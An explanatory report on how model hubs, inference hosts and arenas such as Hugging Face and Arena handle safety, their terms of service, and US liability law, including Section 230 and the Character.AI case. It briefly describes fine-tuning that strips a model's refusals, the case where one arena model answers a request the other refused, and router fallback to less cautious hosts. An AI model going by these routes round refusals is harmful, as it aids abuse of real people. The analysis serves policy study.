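# Safety obligations of platforms that host and compare third-party AI models

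## Hubs, inference hosts and arenas, and what each can see and control

Many AI models reach the public through platforms run by companies that did not build them. Hubs store model files for anyone to download. Inference hosts run the models and sell the answers. Arenas show two models' answers side by side and ask visitors which is better. When a model produces, for example, a sexual image of a real woman without her consent, the platform's share of the blame depends a good deal on what it could see and what it could have stopped, and both vary between platforms.

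A stored model is a set of files that consists mostly of weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and used to compute answers to requests. A model developer, meaning whoever trained or modified the model, can keep the weights private and sell only the answers. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it.

A hub is a site where anyone can upload and download model files. Hugging Face is the best-known general hub, and Civitai specialises in image generation. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) treats uploading by third parties as the defining feature of such sites. It therefore excludes Midjourney, whose users can send requests to its models but cannot easily upload their own versions.

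An inference host, such as Together AI or DeepInfra, runs models on its own computers and gives or sells access to the answers ("inference" means running a trained model). An arena is a site where users compare answers from different models and vote, and the votes produce a public ranking. The largest, Arena (formerly LMArena), began as a student project at UC Berkeley.

Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, said the hub had more than 18 million users sharing over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Gorwa and Veale had found about 300,000 model repositories there in August 2023, so the number of models grew roughly tenfold in three years. Arena's chief executive reported over 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes in a June 2026 letter, *$100M in eight months*.

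### One image model, from upload to arena

In November 2025 Black Forest Labs (2025), an image-generation start-up, released FLUX.2 dev, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (weights) that makes and edits pictures from written instructions. The company put the weights on Hugging Face, along with code for running them at home and a smaller version that runs on consumer graphics cards. The European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues what developers release, found the weights but no training code or list of training data, so the model is open-weight but not open-source. People who download FLUX.2 dev can run and change it, but neither they nor Hugging Face can learn from the release which pictures it was trained on.

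Visitors to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page must log in, share contact information and accept a non-commercial licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses, before downloading the files. This creates a record of who downloaded them. The model then runs on the downloader's own machine, so requests to it never leave that machine and are not recorded.

Commercial services usually have an input filter, which checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter, which checks the answer before it reaches the user. On a private computer, the owner decides whether to use either. Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face can each delete the developer's page, but neither can remove a copy from somebody's hard drive. The gate also applies only to the original page. Another account on the same hub republishes the unmodified weights without a gate, under the developer's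 licence terms. Hugging Face could take that copy down, but Black Forest Labs would have to ask Hugging Face to do it.

Someone unconnected to the developer can then modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change its weights. They can save the result as a complete new model or as an adapter, a small file that others load alongside the original to change its output. An adapter might make an image model produce watercolours or draw one particular person's face. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's trained refusals, and people call the result an uncensored model.

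All this can happen at home, where nobody else sees it. When the stranger uploads the result, the hub receives a file of numbers with a title, a description and perhaps some sample images. Withdrawing the original model at this point does little, because a complete derivative contains its own weights and an adapter still works for everyone who kept the base model.

The stranger wants people without a powerful computer to be able to try the model, so they set up a hosted demo, a web page where visitors use the model while the hub's servers run it. Hugging Face calls these demos Spaces. This is the first point in the chain where the user's request passes through the hub's own machines. The demo's owner writes the code that receives the request, so they can decide whether to add a filter and whether to keep a copy of what visitors type. Hugging Face could also add a filter or shut the demo down.

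Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* describes public demos as open to anyone, with sign-in as a feature the owner may enable, so visitors may not have to identify themselves. Paying customers can also choose a "protected" setting, which keeps the app public but hides its source code from everyone except the owner and collaborators. Outsiders can only find out whether a protected demo has a filter by trying it.

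Hugging Face also pays for some of this through its *Spaces ZeroGPU* scheme, which lends shared graphics processors to demos that visitors can use for free. A free personal account in good standing can host two such demos. Because Hugging Face supplies the chips that run other people's models for visitors, it is hard to describe the company as merely storing files. It can also stop a demo for every visitor at once, but anyone can clone a public demo, and a clone on another computer keeps running.

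Black Forest Labs listed seven inference hosts at launch, including fal, Replicate, Together AI, Cloudflare and DeepInfra. A customer sends a request with an account key, and the host runs the model, returns an image and charges the customer. The full request and image pass through the host, which can filter either one or close the customer's account. If the host drops the model, customers have no copy of the weights, because they received only images.

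The developer, meanwhile, can't see how people use the hosted model. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells inference, tells customers that it never sends what they submit to a model back to the model's creator. Customers have good privacy reasons to want this, but it also means that the developer, which knows the model best, learns nothing about how people misuse it there, and any monitoring falls to the host.

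A host can process a request without keeping its content, though. According to DeepInfra's *Data Privacy* page, the company generally does not log the content of requests. It records details such as a request's identifier and cost, and reserves the right to log a small portion of requests for debugging or security. A host with such a policy can block a bad request as it arrives, but may have very little to search if a victim complains weeks later.

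Open-weight image models compete in arenas and sometimes win. Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0* (October 2025) reported that a Tencent model, with its weights on Hugging Face, had taken first place in LMArena's text-to-image ranking. In the main "battle" mode, a user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, the user votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena's *How It Works* states that the company collects the prompt when the user submits it. Whoever runs the two models for the arena must also receive it.

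Arena can filter prompts and answers and remove a model from its site, but the model's files stay on the hub. In battle mode, users cannot tell whose model is answering, and the model may be unreleased. According to Arena's *FAQ*, developers enter pre-release models under codenames, and Arena shares conversations with developers and in public research datasets after removing what would link them to a person. Arena may therefore be unable to recall users' conversations once it has shared them, much as a hub cannot recall weights that have been downloaded.

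The table sets out what each position makes technically possible. Whether a company uses the power is a separate question.

| Platform role | Sees requests | Can filter | Can remove | Knows the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, files only | No | No | The page and its files, but not downloaded copies | Uploader, by account; downloader where a gate requires log-in |
| Hub, hosted demo | Yes, and so can the demo's owner | Yes, and so can the owner | The running demo, but not clones made elsewhere | Owner, by account; visitor only if the demo requires sign-in |
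| Hub, passing requests to inference hosts | Yes, in transit | Yes, before passing them on | The model from its own routing; hosts can still sell it directly | Yes, by account |
| Inference host | Yes | Yes, both request and answer | The model from its own service only | Direct customers, by account; routed users perhaps not |
| Arena | Yes, and collects them | Yes, both request and answer | The model from its own site only | In part, through the personal data it collects |

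### Several roles in one company

The table's rows are roles because one company can fill several of them. Hugging Face stores files, runs demos and acts as a middleman for inference. Its *Inference Providers* documentation lists eighteen services that a developer can reach with one Hugging Face account, including Hugging Face's own. Hugging Face also sells dedicated hosting, for which it promises on its *Security & Compliance* page to store none of the data passing through and to keep logs for 30 days.

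Hugging Face does not see what people ask of a model they have downloaded from its site. It has more access when they use a demo, which runs on its machines, or send a request through its routing service, which passes the text through its servers. Under its routing policy, the company stores neither the request nor the response, and keeps debugging logs, without user data, for up to 30 days. Users can also enter their own key for an inference host, and their calls then go straight to that host.

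Routing complicates enforcement. A routed user needs no account with the inference host and pays through Hugging Face, so the host may be unable to tell one abusive user from the rest of the traffic. By default the router picks the fastest host that offers the model and switches to another if that one becomes unavailable. If a cautious host withdraws a model, its requests may then go to a less cautious host, and the user might not notice the change. Hugging Face could prevent this for the traffic it routes, but no single host could.

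Other companies also fit more than one category. Replicate accepts uploads like a hub and sells inference. Artificial Analysis, which runs an image arena, put its leaderboard on a Hugging Face Space, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. An obligation written for a company as a whole would therefore fit some of its services badly. Hugging Face, for example, offers both file downloads and demos, often for the same model, and a duty to screen requests is quite feasible for a demo but meaningless for a download.

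Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would put more roles under one company. Nvidia sells the chips that most of this infrastructure runs on and has published more than 500 models on the hub. It has pledged that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who is staying on, told CNBC that the aim is a neutral platform within Nvidia, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026). He told Fortune (2026) that he wants 100 million users in the next few years.

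Not everyone accepts the pledge without question. In *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), Axios said the thing to watch was whether Nvidia would steer developers toward its own products. By late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). As of 4 December 2026 the sale still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies expected to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

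The antitrust worry and the safety question both concern how much of the field distributes its work through Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale had already called the site a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy for this reason. Nvidia's pledge is about neutrality between chips, clouds and model builders. It mentions platform safety once, in a list of things Nvidia could help improve, and does not specify which models the hub should refuse.

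### Content or tool

Deciding what to refuse is harder for models than for posts or photographs. A photograph looks the same to everyone who opens it, so a person or a program can check it against a rule. Looking at a file of weights tells a moderator little, because the model's output depends on what someone asks. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are difficult to moderate because they can contain content and are also open-ended tools.

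Evidence supports the first claim. Researchers can give a language model a phrase from its training data and check whether it continues with the original words. By this test, GPT-J, an open text model, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale compare such a model to a compressed file. If everyone knows how to unpack the file, hosting it amounts to hosting its contents, and a law that held otherwise would let people share child sexual abuse material as model weights.

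The comparison works when a simple request makes the model reproduce the original. It works much less well for semantic reconstruction, where the model assembles something that was in no training file, such as a real person's voice saying new words or a biography pieced together from scattered posts. Because there is no original to search for, even a hub with the complete training data could miss the problem until somebody typed the request that exposed it. For FLUX.2 dev, the hub does not have even a list of the training data.

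Then there is the tool. One abusive image harms the person it shows and may distress those who see it, while a model can turn out such images cheaply and without limit. The same model also makes birthday cards. Gorwa and Veale set out three ways a platform might judge it:

- by intended use, meaning what the developer built it for;
- by realised use, meaning misuse that the platform has learned about;
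- by potential use, meaning what the model could do and how much harm would follow.

They liken these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility regardless of fault).

Intended use is the easiest to check, since a moderator can read the upload's title, description and model card (its documentation page). This works tolerably well for an adapter whose page advertises images of a named actress undressed. But it also gives uploaders a reason not to state a model's purpose, and they can easily write a bland description instead.

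Judging a model by how people actually use it is fairer, but it requires evidence. A hub that only distributes files has no such evidence of its own and must wait for victims, journalists or researchers to provide it. For inference hosts and arenas, the evidence passes through their own machines, and they can use it if they choose to inspect and keep it.

A rule based on potential use would catch uploaders who don't advertise a model's harmful uses, but the platform would have to test every upload, and the largest hub has three million models. Applied strictly, the rule would also remove most good models, because a general image model that can draw a convincing picture of a stranger in a swimsuit can probably be used to make something worse.

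## What the platforms' own terms promise and disclaim

Every platform describes its own obligations in the contract that users accept when they sign up or start using the site. These contracts exist mainly to protect the company, not to state its principles, but they do set out what users may not do and who has agreed to pay if someone gets hurt.

### What the rules forbid

Hugging Face's content policy, part of its terms of service, lists forbidden material. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, a page from a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces much of the list. The list includes sexual content "created without explicit consent", anything sexual involving minors, terrorist content, and other people's private information published without their permission.

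Hugging Face's policy also requires users, before uploading anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to the copy ConductAtlas captured in August 2026. This leaves the uploader to judge how others could misuse a model, which is a lot to ask of a hobbyist who has fine-tuned someone else's image model and doesn't know what was in its training data.

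The clause was not entirely Hugging Face's own idea. In November 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that the company had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance with Australian law. Australians had downloaded models from hubs and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. (The policy still carries a printed date of April 2025, seven months before the announcement. Either Hugging Face did not redate the page or the regulator was slow to announce the change.)

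Civitai is stricter about real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) removed every model and image depicting a real person, famous or not, "regardless of context or rating". Civitai moderators mostly need to recognise that the person depicted is real, while Hugging Face moderators applying the consent rule have to find out whether that person agreed. Civitai's ban also covers harmless work, such as a fan's portrait adapter of a singer. Civitai said it needed the change to keep talking to payment companies, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that it also cited new AI rules in the US and Europe.

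The arenas' written terms ban far more. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), dated 23 February, forbids users to submit or try to generate anything unlawful, sexual, obscene, offensive or profane, anything that depicts or supports violence, and anything that uses another person's likeness without permission. Read literally, this covers much of what people do in arenas, such as asking two models to summarise the *Iliad*, which depicts violence, or asking about a prime minister, an "identifiable person" who presumably never gave permission. Arena almost certainly doesn't mean to ban people for such requests, but the wording gives it grounds to act against almost anyone, and ordinary users can learn very little from it about what Arena actually allows.

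Artificial Analysis' *Terms of Service* (2026) cover Image Lab, a paid service on which users generate images with several models and compare them. Their prohibitions match Arena's, in places word for word, and also name deepfakes and sexualised images of minors. They also forbid users to probe the security of any of the service's models or systematically test its vulnerabilities. A safety researcher who tested whether Image Lab's models refuse requests for sexual images of real people would therefore break the terms unless the company had agreed first.

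### Monitoring, reports and appeals

Arena and Artificial Analysis both state in their terms that the company "may, but is not obligated to" monitor, screen or remove content. Users irrevocably consent to this monitoring and accept that they have no expectation of privacy in what they send.

Drafting the clause this way is reasonable because a company that promised to screen every prompt would break its contract each time a filter missed one. It might be safer promising nothing and screening anyway. The clause therefore only prevents users from complaining that Arena failed to filter prompts, and isn't evidence of whether Arena does so in practice.

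Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* do not promise to look for bad uploads either. Hugging Face may remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern, and may close an account without giving a reason or notice. The terms date from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by October 2026. They override the newer content policy where the two conflict, so this broad discretion would probably prevail over any gentler procedure in that policy.

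Hugging Face has the most developed reporting system. A visitor can report a model from a menu on its page, choosing an ethical problem, a legal problem, a fault or something else. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, this opens a public discussion. That suits an argument about a biased dataset, but it is a bad way to handle a complaint from a woman who has found an adapter made to generate fake nude images of her, since reporting it would draw public attention to it.

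Hugging Face's staff decide what happens next. They can ask the uploader for changes, take the model out of rankings, label it as not suitable for all audiences, disable it, or suspend the account, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can email Hugging Face's legal team. If that fails, they can go to an independent dispute body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith. ConductAtlas found no deadline for answering complaints and no notice period before a suspension.

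The arenas offer less recourse. Arena has a formal procedure for copyright and trademark owners, which requires a signature and a statement under penalty of perjury, but it gives only a general email address to somebody whose face appears in a sexual image. Arena reserves the right to reveal a user's identity to a person who claims that the user's material violated her rights. This could matter a great deal to a victim, but she cannot insist on it. A banned user has no moderation appeal and can only use the general dispute process, which starts with a written notice and a call with the company, then moves to private arbitration, where a hired arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Image Lab's procedure is much the same, except that a user banned for breaking the rules also forfeits any unused credits.

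### How the developer's rules reach the user

Model developers have their own rules, and a platform has to decide how to pass them on. A developer that sells access to its model can attach an acceptable use policy to the service. A developer that publishes weights can put similar restrictions in the licence, the legal permission to copy, run and modify the model. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. One developer might forbid a use that another allows, so a platform serving both would have different rules to pass on for each.

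Hugging Face encouraged use-restricted licences early on. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company accepted that hosting models could amplify harm, and it promoted Open Responsible AI Licenses as part of its response. These licences list forbidden uses and require anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same restrictions on recipients, so in theory the restrictions bind everyone who later obtains it.

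Hugging Face's terms help pass a developer's licence conditions on to downloaders. A model stays under the licence that came with it, nobody may remove the reference to that licence, and anyone who downloads the model does so subject to the accompanying terms. But the licence is an agreement between the developer and the downloader. Hugging Face is usually not a party to it and could not sue a downloader for breaking it.

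A hub could still make people log in and accept the licence before downloading a model, as it does for FLUX.2 dev. It could remove modified models whose pages drop the original restrictions, because its terms forbid uploads that infringe other people's rights. It could also act when a developer complains. These measures don't control what people do with a model on their own computers.

A licence on its own can do little about uncensored models. Someone can remove the refusals trained into a model's weights and upload the result with the licence text unchanged. If the licence does not forbid that kind of modification, the uploader may have complied with it fully. A hub that wanted to exclude such models would need its own rule against them.

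Inference services have more power because they control access, but they use it in different ways. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a service that gives business customers access to models from many developers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out the terms for each model, and two entries show how much those terms differ.

Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock, so the customer agrees to Anthropic's terms directly. The customer and their users must follow Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic can ask the customer for information to verify who they are and what they are doing, and can suspend access if they break the policy.

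AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on the same service. Customers who use them accept "additional terms", which are links to Hugging Face, most of them to the models' licence files. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what the software is used for. Any restriction on how Qwen customers use the models therefore has to come from AWS's general service terms, which AWS also tells customers to read.

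OpenRouter is a router that sends customers' requests to models run by other companies, and its *Terms of Service* describe the business as an aggregator. Customers agree to follow the separate terms of every model they use and to make sure that their own customers do too. They are solely responsible for reading those terms. A small firm whose chatbot switches between ten models must therefore read ten sets of terms and make sure that the chatbot's users follow them, even if those users have never heard of OpenRouter.

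Arena's terms require users to "review and comply with" the requirements of the AI services that answer them. In battle mode, however, users can't read a model's terms beforehand because they don't yet know which model it is. Arena could fix this by writing one policy at least as strict as the strictest developer's, and its broad bans may already come close to that.

### Who pays

The clauses about money are indemnities and liability caps. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, so a user who indemnifies a platform agrees to pay if the user's conduct gets the platform sued. A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other.

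| Terms | What the user must cover | Cap on the company's liability | Main exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Claims connected with the user's use of the service or content | Fees paid in the last 12 months, or $50 for a free service | Fraud, gross negligence, recklessness, wilful or criminal misconduct |
| Arena | Losses from the user's content, use of the service or breach of the terms | The greatest of $100, fees paid in the last three months, or a remedy set by statute | Death or personal injury caused by negligence; injury caused by fraud |
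| Artificial Analysis | Much the same, plus claims from images the user passes on | The greater of $100 or fees paid in the last 12 months | As for Arena, plus gross negligence and intentional misconduct |
| Anthropic, on Bedrock | Claims from the customer's inputs or from breaches of the usage policy | Fees paid in the last 12 months | Either side's promises to indemnify the other |

Anthropic is the only company in the table that indemnifies its customers in return. If someone sues a paying customer because Claude's output infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment, subject to some exclusions. It makes no such promise if the output helps somebody hurt a third person. This pattern is common in business software, where customers worry about copyright claims and negotiate protection from them, but the people a model might injure take no part in the negotiation.

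The indemnities also differ in what they exclude. Hugging Face does not ask users to pay for claims that arise directly from its own gross negligence or recklessness. Arena excludes its own fraud, deception and unconscionable commercial practices, but does not mention negligence. On the wording alone, a user could owe Arena money for a lawsuit that Arena lost because it was negligent. In May 2026, OpenRouter added a promise by users to pay its legal costs, according to ConductAtlas.

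The liability caps are very low for many claims. Arena is free to use, so a user's fees for the last three months are zero and the limit is normally $100. But the exceptions matter more here than the amount, because the $100 limit would not apply if Arena's own negligence physically injured a user.

### An injury traced through Arena's terms

Suppose a man opens Arena's battle mode and asks how to do something dangerous. One of the two unnamed models refuses, and the other gives him instructions. He follows them and injures his neighbour, whose losses come to $200,000.

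The man has broken the ban on content that facilitates violence. Arena may close his account immediately, bar him from coming back and pass his conversation to the police, but the contract doesn't require it to do any of these.

Next, suppose he blames Arena for letting the answer through. He has accepted that he alone is responsible for his use of the output and that Arena had no duty to screen it. He has also acknowledged that Arena supplies the "raw output" of other companies' models "for comparison purposes only" and is not the provider of those models. If a claim for his own financial losses survived these terms, he would usually have to take it to arbitration, and he could normally recover at most $100.

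Suppose the neighbour sues both the man and Arena, and a court orders Arena to pay $50,000 of her losses. Arena can demand that amount plus its reasonable legal fees from the man, because he promised to cover losses arising from his use of the output. His promise also covers Arena's suppliers, which plausibly include the developer of the model that answered. But he already owes the neighbour the other $150,000, and if he has no savings, Arena bears the loss. A separate contract between Arena and the developer determines what they owe each other.

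None of this binds the neighbour, because a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and she did not agree to these terms. The $100 cap limits what Arena owes to "you", the user. The arbitration agreement and jury trial waiver also apply only to him, so she can go to an ordinary court. In Arena's terms, the user does agree that Arena will not be liable "to you or any third party" for inappropriate answers, and Hugging Face's cap is also worded to cover third parties. But the user cannot give up his neighbour's right to sue, and can at most promise to pay if she does.

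Arena's clause for users in the United Kingdom gives outsiders no right to enforce the terms under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, so the neighbour could not use that Act to treat Arena's ban on violent content as a promise made to her. The clause does not affect any rights she has apart from that Act.

If the neighbour uses Arena herself, she has accepted the terms too. The arbitration clause probably would not apply to her injury, because it covers only disputes about her own use of the service. The cap's wording has no such limit, so it might apply to her, but the exception for personal injury caused by negligence would then help her.

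So the general law determines whether Arena owes her anything. Either side could still use the contract as evidence. Arena would point to the statement that it is not the provider. Her lawyer could answer that a ban on violent content shows Arena foresaw such requests, and that the monitoring clause shows it kept the power to stop them.

### Rules on paper

A platform can write a strict ban into its terms without enforcing it. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to enforce its content rules at its own discretion, and adds that ignoring some breaches does not stop it from acting on others. A company with those terms could remove thousands of users a month or none. Klyman found that developers, too, rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. The contracts are good evidence of what each company has committed itself to and how it has divided the financial risk with its users, but they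 don't show how many reports a platform received or what it did about them.

Hugging Face's clause on minimising risk is a partial exception because Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, monitors it. According to eSafety, Australian law requires Hugging Face to enforce its terms once it learns, from a user's report or its own checks, that an uploader has ignored the clause. If it doesn't, it risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

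## Liability under United States law

If the injured neighbour sued Arena in an American court, its first defence would probably be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops people from suing a website over what someone else posted there. Courts have applied it to many kinds of sites for three decades, but none appears to have ruled on a platform that stores, runs or displays another company's AI model.

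### Who created the content

A company claiming Section 230 protection must show that it runs an "interactive computer service", which nearly every website does. It must also show that the lawsuit would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information, and that another "information content provider" supplied that information. A Massachusetts court set out this test in a case about Instagram, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

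An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a platform that helped create illegal content can't shift all responsibility to the user. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case in which the court refused the data company LiveRamp immunity for dossiers sold in LiveRamp's marketplace because the company was partly responsible for creating them.

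*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) is the leading case on when helping with users' content exposes a site to liability. It was decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and fair housing groups said this led to illegal discrimination. The court held that a site helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com could therefore be liable for the answers it required, but not for what users typed into an open comments box.

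In March 2026 a federal judge in California applied this test to generative AI in two rulings on the same day. Both cases concerned fraudulent Facebook adverts for Chinese penny stocks (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. The judge refused immunity because that language was "still the creation of Meta", even if the scammers had inspired it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts. The judge dismissed that case because Meta's tools were neutral and the scammers had made the content.

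Goldman suggests that under *Bouck*, Section 230 could protect little of what generative models produce, except where a model repeats existing material word for word. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and other courts need not follow it.

### A hub, an inference host and an arena

If a stranger uploads an adapter that generates nude pictures of a named actress, the hub has a good claim to immunity under Section 230, because the stranger made the file and a demand to stop distributing it treats the hub as a publisher. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have mostly held that a site keeps its immunity even after a victim has told it about the material. The hub also keeps its immunity if it moderates, because Congress wrote Section 230 partly so that sites could remove some bad posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

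The actress's best reply is that the hub did more than store the file. EZ Lynk is a fairly close comparison. Goldman describes it as a type of app store for "tunes", files that customise a vehicle. The US government sued the company over tunes that disabled emissions controls, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, revived it because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk worked with the tunes' authors. A hub that commissioned the adapter or helped its author improve it would be much closer to EZ Lynk's alleged conduct than one that only accepted an upload.

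An inference host has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230 because, when a customer requests a picture, the host's computers produce an image that did not exist before. The host can argue that the customer supplied the idea, the developer supplied the weights, and its own systems treat every request alike. The law firm Crowell & Moring makes a similar argument for generative AI platforms, relying partly on the Supreme Court's description of Twitter's algorithms as passive and "agnostic" about content. But the Court was deciding whether Twitter had aided terrorists, not whether Section 230 protected it, and those algorithms recommended posts that people had already written.

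Daily Journal argues against immunity, framing the question as whether an AI system's answers are third-party content or something for which its provider is responsible. Justice Neil Gorsuch hinted at a similar view during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, suggesting that a system that writes poetry goes beyond selecting other people's content. An inference host could argue that *Bouck* is different because Meta built its tool as well as running it. This might not be enough, because a company can be responsible "in part", and the developer's share of the responsibility doesn't cancel the host's.

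Arena's position depends on whose servers produce the answer. If a developer's servers do, Arena receives finished text from another company and displays it beside a second answer. Arena can argue that nothing it adds, such as the layout or the voting buttons, makes the text illegal. A plaintiff would say that Arena did more than display the answer, because it chose the models and requested a reply that would not otherwise exist. The plaintiff could also challenge the battle format, because a user whose request one model refuses may still get an answer from the other.

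If Arena runs an open-weight model on machines it controls, it is in much the same position as an inference host. Its legal protection could therefore differ between two answers shown on the same screen.

Section 230 immunity is most valuable at the start of a case, before legal costs grow. In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel held in *California v. Meta* that a company denied this immunity cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that large and small services will now face longer and costlier lawsuits. A start-up with a valid Section 230 defense could run out of money before an appeals court accepted it.

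### Suing over the platform's own conduct

Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over what the platform itself did. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that claims about a service's design or its duty of care have sometimes gone ahead where claims about publishing would have failed. The Massachusetts court allowed claims that Instagram's design injures children. In April 2026, however, the Ninth Circuit upheld Meta's immunity against two Rohingya plaintiffs who blamed Facebook's algorithmic design, according to internetcases' *Posts tagged with "Section 230"*.

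In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the platform owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. American courts seldom require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. The judge in *Bouck* did not apply this general rule because the plaintiffs had alleged that Meta did "more than just sit idle" while fraudsters used its site. Meta also argued that software, not a person, had reviewed the adverts, but the judge replied that Meta had chosen the software and could not use it to excuse its lack of knowledge.

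An inference host that relies on automatic filters might get the same reply. Goldman thinks the judge skipped the hard question of when an automated scan counts as a company's knowledge. The judge had already refused to treat Meta's ban on scams as a promise to keep them out, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped make the false statements, but the same argument brought the case under securities law.

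Product liability can be strict, meaning that a plaintiff must show that a defective product hurt her but need not prove carelessness. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, but some accept claims about an app's design, such as a missing age check. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery that another company sold through its site. A plaintiff might try the same argument against a hub, but hubs mostly give files away, and a court would first have to accept that model weights are a product.

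Aiding and abetting usually requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the Islamic State group (ISIS) use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had given ISIS the same service as everyone else and had no closer connection to the attack. The decision helps a platform that gives abusive users only its standard service, but it is less helpful to one whose staff give special assistance to a customer they know is abusive.

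### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important American case about a company that supplied another firm's AI service began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, a Character Technologies app where people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous people. The founders had worked on language models at Google, which later supplied their company with cloud computing and rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

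Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed two claims against it to proceed. One was that Google had made a component of a defective product. Under Florida law a component maker can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the finished design and that integration caused the defect. The court held that Character Technologies' use of similar technology that Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and processors without which the product would not have existed.

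The other claim was aiding and abetting. The court repeated that a supplier must actually know of the wrong, that ignoring warning signs is not enough, and that routine business services don't count as substantial help. It found Garcia's allegations sufficient because Google's staff had studied the dangers of the model that she said the app was built on. The court distinguished *Taamneh* on the ground that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies and offered them only to sophisticated customers, whereas Twitter had served the general public.

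By that reasoning, an inference host looks more like Twitter if it sells everyone the same standard access, and more like Google if it builds a dedicated service for a single app after its own staff have warned about the model. The ruling gives less support to a claim against a hub that only stored a file, although a hub that also sells dedicated hosting, as Hugging Face does, could face the same question about that service.

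The court also found that the defendants could owe a duty of care, because they had released something with foreseeable risks that they could control. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also warns that the component theory could make model suppliers strictly liable for whatever other companies build with their models, and so push developers to keep their models to themselves.

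Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the evidence, and the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the agreement "in principle" covered several similar lawsuits. The court's earlier order is still useful to plaintiffs' lawyers, but the court issued it on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true, and it doesn't bind other courts.

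### Lawsuits so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have sued Hugging Face or Civitai over a model that a user uploaded. There is also no known ruling against an independent inference host or an arena, but this is less certain because the arenas' terms send most users' disputes to private arbitration. Victims have mostly sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceXAI), which develops the Grok models and runs them for the public.

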